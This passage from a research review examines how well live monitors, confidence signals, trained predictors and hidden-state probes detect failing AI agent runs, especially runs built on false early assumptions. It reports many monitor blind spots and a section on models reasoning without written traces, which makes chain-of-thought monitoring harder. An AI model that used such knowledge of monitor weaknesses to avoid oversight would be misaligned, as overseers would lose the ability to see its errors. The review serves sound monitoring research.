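Fan and colleagues tested more directly whether step labels help in choosing among several attempts at the same question. They used eight attempts at each question from GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions. A judge first kept the attempts it predicted would succeed, then used its step labels to pick one. For all five judges, this was more accurate than using the predicted outcome alone. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, the best of the five, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.2%. A perfect selector would have reached 77.4%.

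Carrying errors forward appeared to help DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, whose accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% when it judged each step independently. This makes sense for runs built on a false assumption, where one wrong step followed by 20 competent ones would otherwise look nearly perfect. But a weaker judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking, chose better when it judged steps independently. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so even the thinking model's drop would be only seven questions.

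Choosing among attempts works only if at least one is right, and repeated attempts often share the same false assumption. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared incorrect patches from repeated runs of the same coding model on the same task. The patches were nearly identical, which suggests the model misread the problem the same way each time.

Using several models would help with some of these tasks. In the same study, 16 tasks produced silent failures in only one of four models, so another model might have supplied a correct patch or at least a visible failure. But on seven tasks, at least three of the four models failed silently, and eight of the tasks went unsolved by every model in every run. In these cases the obvious reading of the bug report pointed away from the real fix.

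## Whether a monitor can see the error while the run is in progress

The judges in TRAVERSE could read each run to its end, and they still found the exact first mistake in fewer than a third of the faulty software and terminal runs. A live monitor has only the prefix. Its job can also mean three different things:

- *Recognition*: telling that a run is already lost.
- *Early warning*: raising an alarm while the agent can still recover.
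- *Diagnosis*: naming the false belief.

The website run locked in at step 6, so an alarm at step 10 would count as recognition. An early warning would have to come between steps 2 and 6. A diagnosis would be that the agent believes it is inside the repository and has never checked.

A monitor can detect that a run is in trouble without identifying the false assumption behind it. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, some part of the system flagged a deviation. The flag came from the erring agent itself or its orchestrator in 17 runs, from a tool or verifier in nine and from another agent in three. One flag, an entry in a progress ledger, recorded that the team was going in a loop but not which belief was behind it.

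*AgentForesight* (2026), which trains a small model to monitor teams of agents as they work, describes a case in which two other models failed to locate an error. At step 3 a search agent returned Horwich instead of Bolton, and the manager agent carried the wrong town through to the end. Gemini 3 Flash raised its alarm at step 2, over the manager's plan, before the error had occurred. DeepSeek-V4-Pro monitored the whole run and labelled it safe. The paper uses this case to show where its own model does better, so it isn't evidence of how often the other two fail.

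Diagnosis is sometimes possible when early warning is not. After step 2 of the website run, the terminal has printed nothing. By Bayes' rule, a monitor should update its estimate as follows:

odds(outside | empty) = odds(outside) × Pr(empty | outside) / Pr(empty | inside).

The agent's command prints nothing whether or not it finds the repository, so the last fraction is 1 and the empty output shouldn't change the estimate. If one such command in twenty ends in the wrong folder, the monitor should put the risk at 5%, which is too low for an alarm. But it can already report, with near certainty, that the agent is relying on a location it hasn't confirmed.

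### The prefix monitor

Zhao and colleagues tested directly whether a monitor could recognize that a run had passed lock-in. The monitor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working separately from the agents. They took 600 runs, half failed and half successful, from all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, and cut each run at several points chosen relative to its lock-in step. This gave 2,659 prefixes. The monitor read each prefix and predicted whether the run had already passed lock-in, without knowing how the run ended. In one condition it received only the task's name, and in the other it also received the task's core requirements.

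| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Precision | 82% |
| Recall, task name only | 18.2% |
| Recall, name and requirements | 28.8% |
| Median lead time before lock-in | 0 steps |
| Failures flagged before lock-in | 3.7% to 8.7% |

When the monitor flagged a run as lost, it was usually right, but even with the requirements it missed about seven in ten cases. It flagged between 11 and 26 of the 300 failed runs before lock-in.

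Zhao and colleagues conclude that the monitor lacks foresight, but this result is partly due to the question they asked it. The correct answer to "has this run passed lock-in?" is "no" at every step before lock-in, so a perfect monitor would have a lead time of zero. Their labels count an earlier flag as a false alarm, even if it was a good prediction. A prompt asking whether the agent was likely to fail, or whether it was relying on something unchecked, might have produced earlier warnings and more false alarms.

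The low recall is a more serious result, because recognition was the task in the prompt. Some of it may be due to where the runs were cut off. The first visible sign of failure typically comes a few steps after lock-in, so many of the prefixes probably ended before it appeared. A monitor that kept reading the website run would have reached the git error at step 23 and recognized the failure, but much too late to save the 16 steps of web pages.

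In 39.1% of failed runs, there was no fix window between the decisive error and lock-in. Even a better monitor could have helped in those runs only by flagging an action before the agent carried it out.

### Self-revealing and specification-relative failures

The requirements raised recall much more for some causes of failure than for others.

| Cause of failure | Recall, task name only | Recall, name and requirements |
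|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |

Zhao and colleagues call a failure *self-revealing* if the agent's behavior alone shows it. Most environment errors are self-revealing. For example, an agent that can't reach a server keeps getting errors and retrying, so a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing what the agent is supposed to produce.

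A *specification-relative* failure is visible only to a reader who knows the requirement the agent violated. For example, an agent that forgets to compress its output file may work smoothly from start to finish. The monitor caught almost none of these failures when it wasn't given the requirement.

False premises are closer to the specification-relative failures. Recall on those failures more than doubled when the monitor had the requirements, but it still missed two-thirds of them. The requirements help only if the false belief leads to work that visibly conflicts with them. In the sudo run, the task called for /srv/shared, but from step 5 the agent was building its directory under its own home folder. A reader with the requirements can see that conflict in the log. In the website run, the requirements place the site inside the repository, and the agent appears to be building it there. To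 see the conflict, a monitor would also need to know that /app is not in the repository, a fact about the environment that is not in the log before step 23.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the requirements had raised recall by helping the monitor guess which tasks were hard. The monitor's false-positive rate on early prefixes of successful runs stayed at 2% to 3%, so it probably wasn't flagging every task that looked difficult.

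Alarms that count error messages can catch only failures that produce one. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of agents whose tools malfunction, recommends monitoring what tools return as well as their errors, because the faults that agents miss don't show up on error-rate dashboards either. An empty response is one of the hardest results to check this way, since it is often the correct output of a working command.

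### Precision where failures are rarer

The 82% precision comes from a test in which half of the runs had failed, and it would be lower for agents that fail less often. If *P* is precision, *R* recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

P / (1 − P) = (R / F) × (lost prefixes / other prefixes).

In the test, the ratio of correct flags to false alarms is 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. If lost prefixes become five times rarer relative to other prefixes, the ratio falls to about 0.9, so false alarms outnumber correct flags.

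| Ratio of lost prefixes to others | Precision |
|---|---|
| As in the test | 82% |
| Half as high | 69% |
| One fifth as high | 48% |
| One tenth as high | 31% |

False alarms also add up when a live monitor reads the same run many times, as they do when a judge labels many steps. If each of ten readings of a healthy run had an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one false alarm about 22% of the time. Neighboring prefixes are nearly identical, so the readings aren't independent and the real figure would be lower, though still above the 2% to 3% measured on single prefixes.

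### Signals of uncertainty during a run

Having a large model read every prefix of a run takes a lot of computation. Asking the agent how confident it is, or checking the probabilities it assigned to its own words, takes much less. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such signals predict failure as a run goes on.

The study used five models with public weights, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. It excluded closed models because the token probabilities it needed are unavailable for them. Each agent could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted every question eight times, for about 25,800 runs in all.

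Li and colleagues tracked five signals at each step. One was *verbal confidence*, a number from 0 to 100 that the agent gave with each tool call. The other four came from token probabilities. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probability to the text it writes, and entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. The remaining two signals are based on the least likely token and the highest entropy within a step.

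They then took the runs of at least 11 steps, cut them at every tenth of their length, and calculated each signal's AUROC from the information available at that point. At the end of the run, verbal confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 model-benchmark pairs. No signal had a mean above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run.

Classifiers trained on all five signals did no better than verbal confidence alone at any point. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the halfway figure from 0.60 to 0.62.

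These scores would make a poor alarm. Suppose that a monitor predicts failure whenever confidence is below a threshold:

| Threshold | Halfway: precision | Halfway: recall | End: precision | End: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68% | 62% | 95% | 46% |
| 90 | 64% | 96% | 88% | 76% |

About 62% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have a precision of about 62%. Halfway through a run, the precision at a threshold of 90 is hardly better than that.

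### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues explain the weak early signals by *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. One question asked for the headmaster of a school in the 1940s to 1960s who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70 and then 65. Its confidence fell to 60 when it switched to the Nobel clue and to 55 when it combined the clues. In the next step it found the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 85 and finally 95. Its confidence was lowest just before it found the answer, and the earlier scores were for searches it later dropped.

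The researchers detected switches by looking for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. When checked against 200 hand-labelled runs, this method found about three-quarters of the switches and almost never reported a false one.

Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and a correct answer was below 0.15 in absolute value. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The same pattern held among easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. But the steps after the last switch are closer to the end, when an agent has more evidence, which could explain part of the rise. A live monitor couldn't use the pattern directly, because the last switch can't be identified as the last while the run is in progress.

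The wording of the confidence question might also explain why confidence is a weak predictor early in a run. In the main experiments, the agent rated how likely its next action was to find relevant information, and an agent on the wrong trail may reasonably expect its next search to return relevant pages. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts, which asked for the chance that the current path would lead to the correct final answer. Confidence was again a weak predictor early on and a good one at the end. This suggests that the wording isn't the main problem, although they tested the prompts on only one model and two benchmarks.

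Confidence was more useful in terminal work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its AUROC for three of the models was already 0.66 to 0.76 after a fifth of the run, and 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands leave lasting changes, so an agent can't drop a bad start as easily as it can drop a search. Switches were indeed rarer there, at about two per run.

A simpler reason may be that these figures compare runs of different tasks. An agent may report low confidence early because the task is hard, even if it hasn't made an error yet. Predictors trained on many past runs, like the one in *PrefixGuard* (2026), can also pick up the difficulty of a task.

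### Why confidence misses a sincere false belief

Confidence should be an especially poor alarm for false early assumptions, for a reason that has nothing to do with path switching. An agent's estimate of success depends on what it believes. Let *A* be an assumption and *S* success. The chance of success is

Pr(S) = Pr(A) × Pr(S | A) + Pr(not A) × Pr(S | not A).

Suppose the assumption is true in 70% of such runs, and the agent has a 90% chance of success when it is true and a 5% chance when it is false. The overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 65%. An agent that treats the assumption as settled reports 90%. It gives every run this same score, whether the assumption is true or false, so the AUROC is 0.5.

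Better calibration wouldn't fix this. A well-calibrated agent would report 65% instead of 90%, but it would still report the same figure in both groups of runs. Li and colleagues found that agents were badly overconfident, averaging 77% confidence halfway through runs of which only 31% would succeed. Subtracting 46 points from every score would correct the average but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

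The agent's confidence can separate the two groups only if the agent gets evidence that differs between them and uses it. In the website run, the agent got no such evidence for 20 steps. Meanwhile, each page it wrote without an error was a small reason to be more confident, since it would expect smooth progress if it were in the right place.

Confidence may be most informative in search tasks, because an agent that has settled on an answer can compare it with the clues in the question, and a wrong answer will often fail to fit. In the runs Li and colleagues studied, final confidence was 15 points above the average for the first 70% of the run when the answer was right, and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. An agent that is mistaken about which folder it is in has no similar test of that belief unless it looks for one.

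Confidence can still carry information if an agent has some doubt about an assumption, because that doubt will vary from run to run. Final confidence also predicted failure fairly well on Terminal-Bench (AUROC 0.79 to 0.87), and false premises probably caused some of those failures. Li and colleagues didn't sort failures by cause, so their results can't show whether confidence misses false premises more often than other errors.

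Training models to reason doesn't reliably make them better at recognizing faulty results. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, models trained to reason changed their next action after a fault more often than ordinary versions of the same models did, but they treated fewer of the faulty results as problems and recovered no more often.

### An outside monitor on search runs

A separate model monitoring the run doesn't have to share the agent's assumption. In a small test, Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 read prefixes of BrowseComp runs by the older GLM-4.7. GLM-5.1 judged the risk of failure from patterns in the agent's behavior, mainly repeated unsuccessful searches.

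| Share of run completed | AUROC, outside monitor | AUROC, agent's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.622 | 0.555 |
| 30% | 0.663 | 0.584 |
| 50% | 0.680 | 0.560 |
| 70% | 0.727 | 0.584 |
| 90% | 0.767 | 0.701 |
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.933 |

The outside monitor did better than the agent's own confidence at every point until the end, when the agent's confidence did better. An AUROC of 0.680 halfway through is modest. Li and colleagues ran the test on one agent and one benchmark, and they present it as an illustration.

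Repeated failed searches are also easy to spot, and they tend to occur on hard questions. The website agent showed no similar difficulty until step 23. The test therefore offers some evidence that monitors can detect struggling agents, but little evidence about whether they can detect agents that are working smoothly on a false assumption.

### When agents write down less of their reasoning

So far the monitors have been able to read what the agent wrote between its actions. This was very useful in the sudo run, where the agent wrote that it seemed to lack sudo privileges, directly below a message showing only that the program was missing. A monitor could compare the two and identify the false belief at step 2. Without the written reasoning, it would see the agent try to create a directory in one place and then in others, and would have to guess why.

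Losing this text would probably hurt diagnosis most, because the agent's beliefs appear more plainly there than elsewhere. Recognition depends more on actions and results, which would still be in the log.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests of models. In the accompanying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. AISI is mainly concerned with agents that take unauthorized actions, but its *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes among the things a monitor should detect.

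Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that models have to reason in writing to solve sufficiently hard problems, which gives monitors something to read. Models can now solve a wider range of problems without writing out their reasoning. According to Neely (2026), in *Give your agent a job it cannot finish*, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing any working, including some that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes.

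*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test on a wider range of tasks. It estimates that the longest tasks the model has an even chance of completing without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The same authors had earlier forecast, from data up to April 2026, that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

OpenAI reported the same trend in its model card for GPT-6 Astra, which, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, describes "a substantial decrease" from previous models in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned at greater length.

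Chain-of-thought monitorability may continue to decline. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of it: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how far it can control what that reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved what models could do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over it. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

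A model that can reason without writing its reasoning down won't necessarily do so on a long task. The log also records each command and its result, so an agent can't build a website without leaving a record, though its reasoning between actions may be missing.

For false early assumptions, that loss may have begun long before GPT-6 Astra. The argument by Korbak and colleagues applies to hard reasoning, but an agent needs hardly any reasoning to conclude that an empty response means success. Even the website agent, which wrote down its plan to enter the repository, did not explicitly state in the published excerpt that it had entered. A monitor that relies on stated assumptions will miss those that seemed too obvious to write down.

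## Whether trained failure predictors detect bad runs or only hard tasks

Most of the monitors in the last section were prompted general-purpose models or signals from the agent itself. Developers can also train a monitor on finished runs. They cut each run into prefixes, label each prefix, and fit a model that turns a prefix into a risk score. The monitor then scores new runs as they happen. Developers usually set its alarm threshold so that it interrupts only a small share of successful runs.

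Trained predictors often have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026). That is far better than the early signals in the last section. But the paper argues that much of this success comes from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. A predictor that does only this could help someone decide which tasks to attempt, but it couldn't detect whether a run in progress has gone wrong.

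### Labelling the prefixes

A finished run has one label, pass or fail. The simplest approach is to copy that label to every prefix of the run, but this would label the website run a failure at step 1, before the agent had made any mistake. A successful run of the same task might start with the same step, so the training data would contain identical prefixes with opposite labels.

These conflicts do little harm if the aim is only to forecast the outcome. If ten runs open identically and four fail, the model learns to score that opening at 0.4, which is the correct probability of failure. But the score is misleading if someone reads it as a sign that the agent has already made a mistake.

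Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) copy the outcome in this way in *StopLoss*. Their monitor reads the number of steps so far and the three most recent actions with their results. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 61,315 such excerpts from 4,867 coding tasks, then tested them on runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At step 5, the main version's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.65.

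Monitoring 425 of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on SWE-bench Verified with StopLoss cost an estimated $0.44. Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor cost $33.20, more than the runs themselves. But StopLoss stopped only 5.0% of the failing runs, along with 1.0% of the successful ones. On SWE-bench Pro, it stopped 43.5% of Luna's failing runs and 27.8% of the successful ones.

A three-step window is also poorly suited to detecting false early assumptions. By step 12 of the website run, it would contain only competent web development and would no longer include the command from step 2.

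*PrefixGuard* labels a prefix as failing only if the run fails soon afterward. For a run of *T* steps, the label at step *t* is

p_t = 1 if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, and 0 otherwise,

where *H* is the chosen horizon. With *H* = 5, a failed run of 30 steps counts as safe until step 24 and as failing from step 25. This protects the sound beginning, but it also marks as safe most of the steps in which an agent builds on a false assumption. With a horizon of three, the website run would count as safe through at least step 19, although it locked in at step 6. An infinite horizon is the same as copying the outcome.

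The predictor is a small recurrent network that updates its summary of the run after each step. The data are 62,227 runs from four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service, office-style skills and terminal work. The network ranked risky prefixes better than four older log-monitoring methods in all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. The table gives its results on terminal tasks, with the threshold set to interrupt about 10% of successful runs.

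| Horizon | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average share of a failed run left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 96% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 18 steps | 87% | 10.2% | 39% |
| Infinite | 88% | 10.9% | 62% |

The apparent early warning in the last row, which prompted monitors couldn't give, could come from the network learning how often agents fail each task. All 89 terminal tasks appear in both the training and test data, with about 270 training runs for each, and file names and commands can easily reveal which task a run belongs to. *PrefixGuard* states that its performance on new tasks is unmeasured.

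*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) labels the prefixes by whether they come before the *key step*, the first critical error that the agent never corrected and that later evidence links to the failure. Earlier prefixes count as on track, and the rest as tending toward failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the key steps. On 150 runs that people also labelled, 80.0% of its choices were within one step of theirs.

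Pan and colleagues collected 2,183 runs by five models on two web-browsing benchmarks. Their predictor uses counts of events such as repeated actions and errors. It can also measure how much the agent's answers differ when the agent is asked ten times what it would do next. With both kinds of information, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.85, depending on the model and benchmark.

At a threshold of 0.5, predictors trained on copied outcomes would have stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, compared with about 28% for predictors trained on key steps. Key-step labels mark fewer prefixes as failing, which lowers scores generally, so raising the threshold would produce part of the same drop. When Pan and colleagues limited false stops to 20% of successful runs, the best key-step predictors caught about 44% of failed runs on each benchmark.

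### Learning from several runs of the same task

A developer can keep a predictor from relying on difficulty by making it compare runs of the same task. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did this during training in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. They had Qwen3.6-27B attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 11 times, and they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor on 350 of the tasks. The monitor reads the bug report, the last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code.

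Part of the training pairs a prefix from a successful run with one from a failed run of the same task, both cut at about the same fraction of their length. If the monitor gives them scores s₊ and s₋, where a higher score means that success is more likely, the penalty is

−log σ(s₊ − s₋), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The penalty is 0.69 when the two runs score equally and 0.13 when the successful run scores 2 higher. Knowing how hard the task is doesn't help lower the penalty, because both runs attempt the same task.

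The monitor also learns from each run's final outcome and from a measure of progress, which Wang, Lyu and colleagues obtained by replaying the agent's commands and checking how many of the tests for the bug already passed. Both signals still reward the monitor for recognizing hard tasks, and both have more weight in training than the paired comparison.

With false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, the monitor caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failing runs, compared with 19.8% for a rule based only on the number of steps. A version of the monitor given only the bug report, without the agent's recent steps, caught 22.8%, presumably helped by the step count, which is part of the alarm rule. Reading the recent steps therefore improved recall, but about three-quarters of that recall was available without them. The monitor also raises no alarms in the first 20 steps, when its scores are too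 noisy.

Precog-RM, from Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, makes the comparison within a task when it is used as well as when it is trained. It represents each run as a point, placed so that runs of a task with similar outcomes lie close together. For a new task, it takes some labelled runs and finds the average position of the successes and of the failures. It then judges another run by its distance *d* from each average:

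Pr(fail) = e^(−d_fail) / (e^(−d_fail) + e^(−d_pass)).

A run at distance 1 from the average failure and 2 from the average success gets a failure probability of 0.73.

Gill and colleagues tested this on customer service, function calling and simulated medical diagnosis, with 50 runs per task from each of three models. They kept only tasks that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and calculated the AUROC separately for each task. The averages ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, so the predictors could distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task. But the predictors were given complete runs, including how the work ended.

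A version for unfinished runs predicts an outcome only when it is confident. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs early and was right about 84% of those. This cut total steps by 20%, so a typical stop probably came around the middle of a run. On medical diagnosis, it usually declined to predict, and the predictions it did make were close to chance. Unlike within-task AUROC, accuracy can be high even if a predictor can't tell good runs from bad runs of the same task. If an agent solves a task nine times in ten, always predicting success would be right 90% of the time.

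Precog-RM needs labelled runs of the same task. Someone giving an agent a new job doesn't have these, but developers do when they train an agent by letting it attempt each task many times. In one such test, stopping runs early cut training computation by 47.3%, but the trained agent's success rate was 31.9% instead of 35.0%.

### How task difficulty raises the AUROC

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate their objection with two SWE-bench tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor could ignore the content of each run and simply assign it the failure rate of its task, which is 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one.

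Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs. A correctly ranked pair earns one point, and a tie earns half a point.

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
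| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The AUROC is 0.90 overall. Within each task every pair is a tie, so the AUROC there is 0.50.

The overall figure, called the *pooled* AUROC, is a weighted average:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross,

where *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task and the same model. Here *w* is 18/100, A_within is 0.50 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.988, which again gives 0.90.

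*w* becomes tiny as a benchmark grows. With 250 copies of the easy task and 250 of the hard one, only 4,500 of 6.25 million pairs, or 0.07%, would be same-task pairs. If the cross-task comparisons stayed the same, a perfect ranking within every task would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

A high pooled AUROC doesn't show whether a predictor detects real mistakes or only recognizes hard tasks, because either ability would improve its performance on cross-task pairs. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes the same argument about models solving mathematics problems and points out the extreme case of a dataset with only one attempt per problem, where *w* is zero and the AUROC includes no comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

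| Predictor | Test tasks also in training data | Runs that its main results compare |
|---|---|---|
| PrefixGuard | Yes | All tasks together |
| Web-agent monitor | No | All tasks together |
| Fail-Fast | No | All tasks together |
| StopLoss | No | All tasks together |
| Precog-RM | No, but it receives labelled runs of them | Same task |

StopLoss has one test run per task and agent, so its test data never include both a failed and a successful run of the same task by the same agent. Most of these studies keep test tasks out of the training data, which prevents a predictor from memorizing their failure rates, but the predictor can still learn general signs of a hard task, such as a long bug report.

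### Results within tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then measured both kinds of AUROC on collections of repeated runs. One contains 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a coding scaffold, with three Llama 3 models. Another contains 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B on SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks. In more than 99.9% of the pairs in these collections, the two runs differ in task or model.

They trained predictors on features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the text itself. On the SWE-agent runs, the results were:

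| Turns seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None; failure rate only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The last row shows a predictor like the one in the two-task example. It has by far the best pooled score, even though it uses no part of the run it evaluates.

On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Using the same features for both collections didn't remove the difference.

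Other developers' predictors did no better early in a run. EarlyEval, a released system for predicting outcomes, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was 0.50 at the same point, between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps, and still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also rebuilt Automata, a predictor with a published pooled AUROC of 0.80 on complete SWE-agent runs. Their version matched that result, but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.51. Overall, early monitors scored about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks, far below the level they estimate is needed to make stopping runs worthwhile.

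They also found a problem with tests that cut runs at a fraction of their final length. A quarter of a 100-step run is 25 steps and a quarter of a 20-step run is five, so a predictor can infer a run's final length from the size of the prefix. This can help it predict failure, because failed runs are often longer. Automata had an AUROC of 0.63 when runs were cut at 25%, compared with 0.57 when they were cut at a fixed turn that showed it about as much of the run. Last Step Matters, the study of confidence signals, also cut runs at tenths of their length, so its outside monitor may have had some of the same advantage.

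### Hidden-state probes

An agent's hidden states, the lists of numbers its model computes to produce each word, may contain information that is missing from the text of the run. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the run will fail.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang et al., 2026) reports that probes can predict failure from the agent's first action, when predictors that see only the agent's behavior are barely better than chance. The experiments used three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters in a text-based crafting game and a simulated web shop. Using the probes to stop runs, with a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish, saved between 25% and 60% of the text the agents would have generated.

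Ruan and colleagues tested each probe only on tasks it hadn't seen. But the probes' scores still pool runs of different tasks, and before the agent has made any mistake, a model's hidden states might already encode that a crafting recipe has many steps.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on SWE-bench runs by two other models with public weights, each of which had attempted 500 tasks ten times. After one to ten turns, the average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models. The probes themselves worked, since they could almost perfectly identify which repository the agent was working in and they recovered an outcome that the researchers had planted as a check. For one model, the test could rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53.

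Bulut found a similar gap when reconstructing a published probe for mathematical reasoning. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.85 when pooled across problems but 0.50, which is chance, within problems.

These results cast doubt on the claim that hidden states show from the start that a run will fail, but they don't refute it for the agents Ruan and colleagues studied, which were much smaller and did different work. Ruan and colleagues' data include four or eight runs of every task, so one could calculate the within-task AUROC directly.

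### Later steps and weaker agents

The within-task signal gets stronger as a run continues. Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. The rise in the SWE-agent table might be partly due to short runs dropping out, but this comparison follows the same runs throughout. The stronger signal later in a run fits the decision by Wang, Lyu and colleagues to allow no alarms in the first 20 steps.

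Failures by weaker agents were also easier to predict. On LiveClawBench, a benchmark of everyday assistant work, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest of 17 models and below 0.50 for the two strongest. The collection has only about 1,000 same-task pairs, or roughly 60 per model, so the individual figures are noisy. But the same pattern appeared among the Llama models, where the AUROC after ten turns was 0.64 for the smallest and 0.57 for the largest. Perhaps weaker agents fail in more visible ways, by repeating themselves or causing errors. If so, these predictors will become less useful as agents improve.

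A predictor may also score low early in a run because there is nothing to detect yet. If ten attempts begin with the same two steps, no predictor can tell at step 2 which of them will fail. In other runs the outcome is settled early. Shen and colleagues saw one run where no continuation succeeded after step 6. The within-task results don't show how often early predictors missed a signal and how often there was no signal to find.

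### Traps that catch every run

The within-task AUROC has a serious limitation for detecting false early assumptions, because it uses only tasks with both successes and failures, which made up 27.6% of tasks on SWE-rebench. If a misleading bug report causes an agent to make the same false assumption in every attempt, and every attempt fails, the task is excluded. The near-identical wrong patches in *Confident and Wrong* were failures of this kind.

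Detecting such a trap would improve a predictor's score only when runs from different tasks are compared, so the predictor would appear to detect only difficulty. Some of what Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues attribute to difficulty may therefore be useful information about likely false assumptions. But a warning based on that information would be the same for every run of the task, and a developer could give it before the agent started.

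### Predicting failure and finding a false assumption

None of these studies sorts its results by the cause of failure, so they don't measure how well a trained predictor detects false premises. Their examples mostly show agents visibly struggling. In one run from Pan and colleagues, an agent had to set a date in January 2030 and clicked "Previous Month" twice instead of opening the list of years. The risk score jumped at the repeated click, and again when ten queries about the next action produced seven different targets. An agent working smoothly in the wrong folder would show neither sign.

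A detector of false assumptions would also have to identify the false belief. Its findings could be correct even when a run succeeds, since nearly all successful coding runs contain some false claim. Judging it by how well it predicts failure would therefore count many correct findings as false alarms.

*PrefixGuard* includes a small experiment that is closer to checking assumptions. It converts the predictor into a diagram with a few states, each of which groups prefixes of similar risk. Its developers then added an explicit rule for customer-service runs: between any two changes to the records, the agent must look something up. In one state, where the average risk of failure within three steps was 13.8%, the rule separated the prefixes into three groups:

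| Agent's behavior so far | Prefixes | Risk of failure within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Has followed the rule, with no lookup pending | 283 | 9.8% |
| Has made a change and not yet looked anything up | 53 | 15.8% |
| Has broken the rule | 69 | 30.8% |

Unlike the risk score alone, the rule can show a user what the agent skipped. But the comparison mixes runs of different tasks, and hard tasks may require more changes in a row, so difficulty could explain some of this gap too.

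## Recording assumptions and testing them

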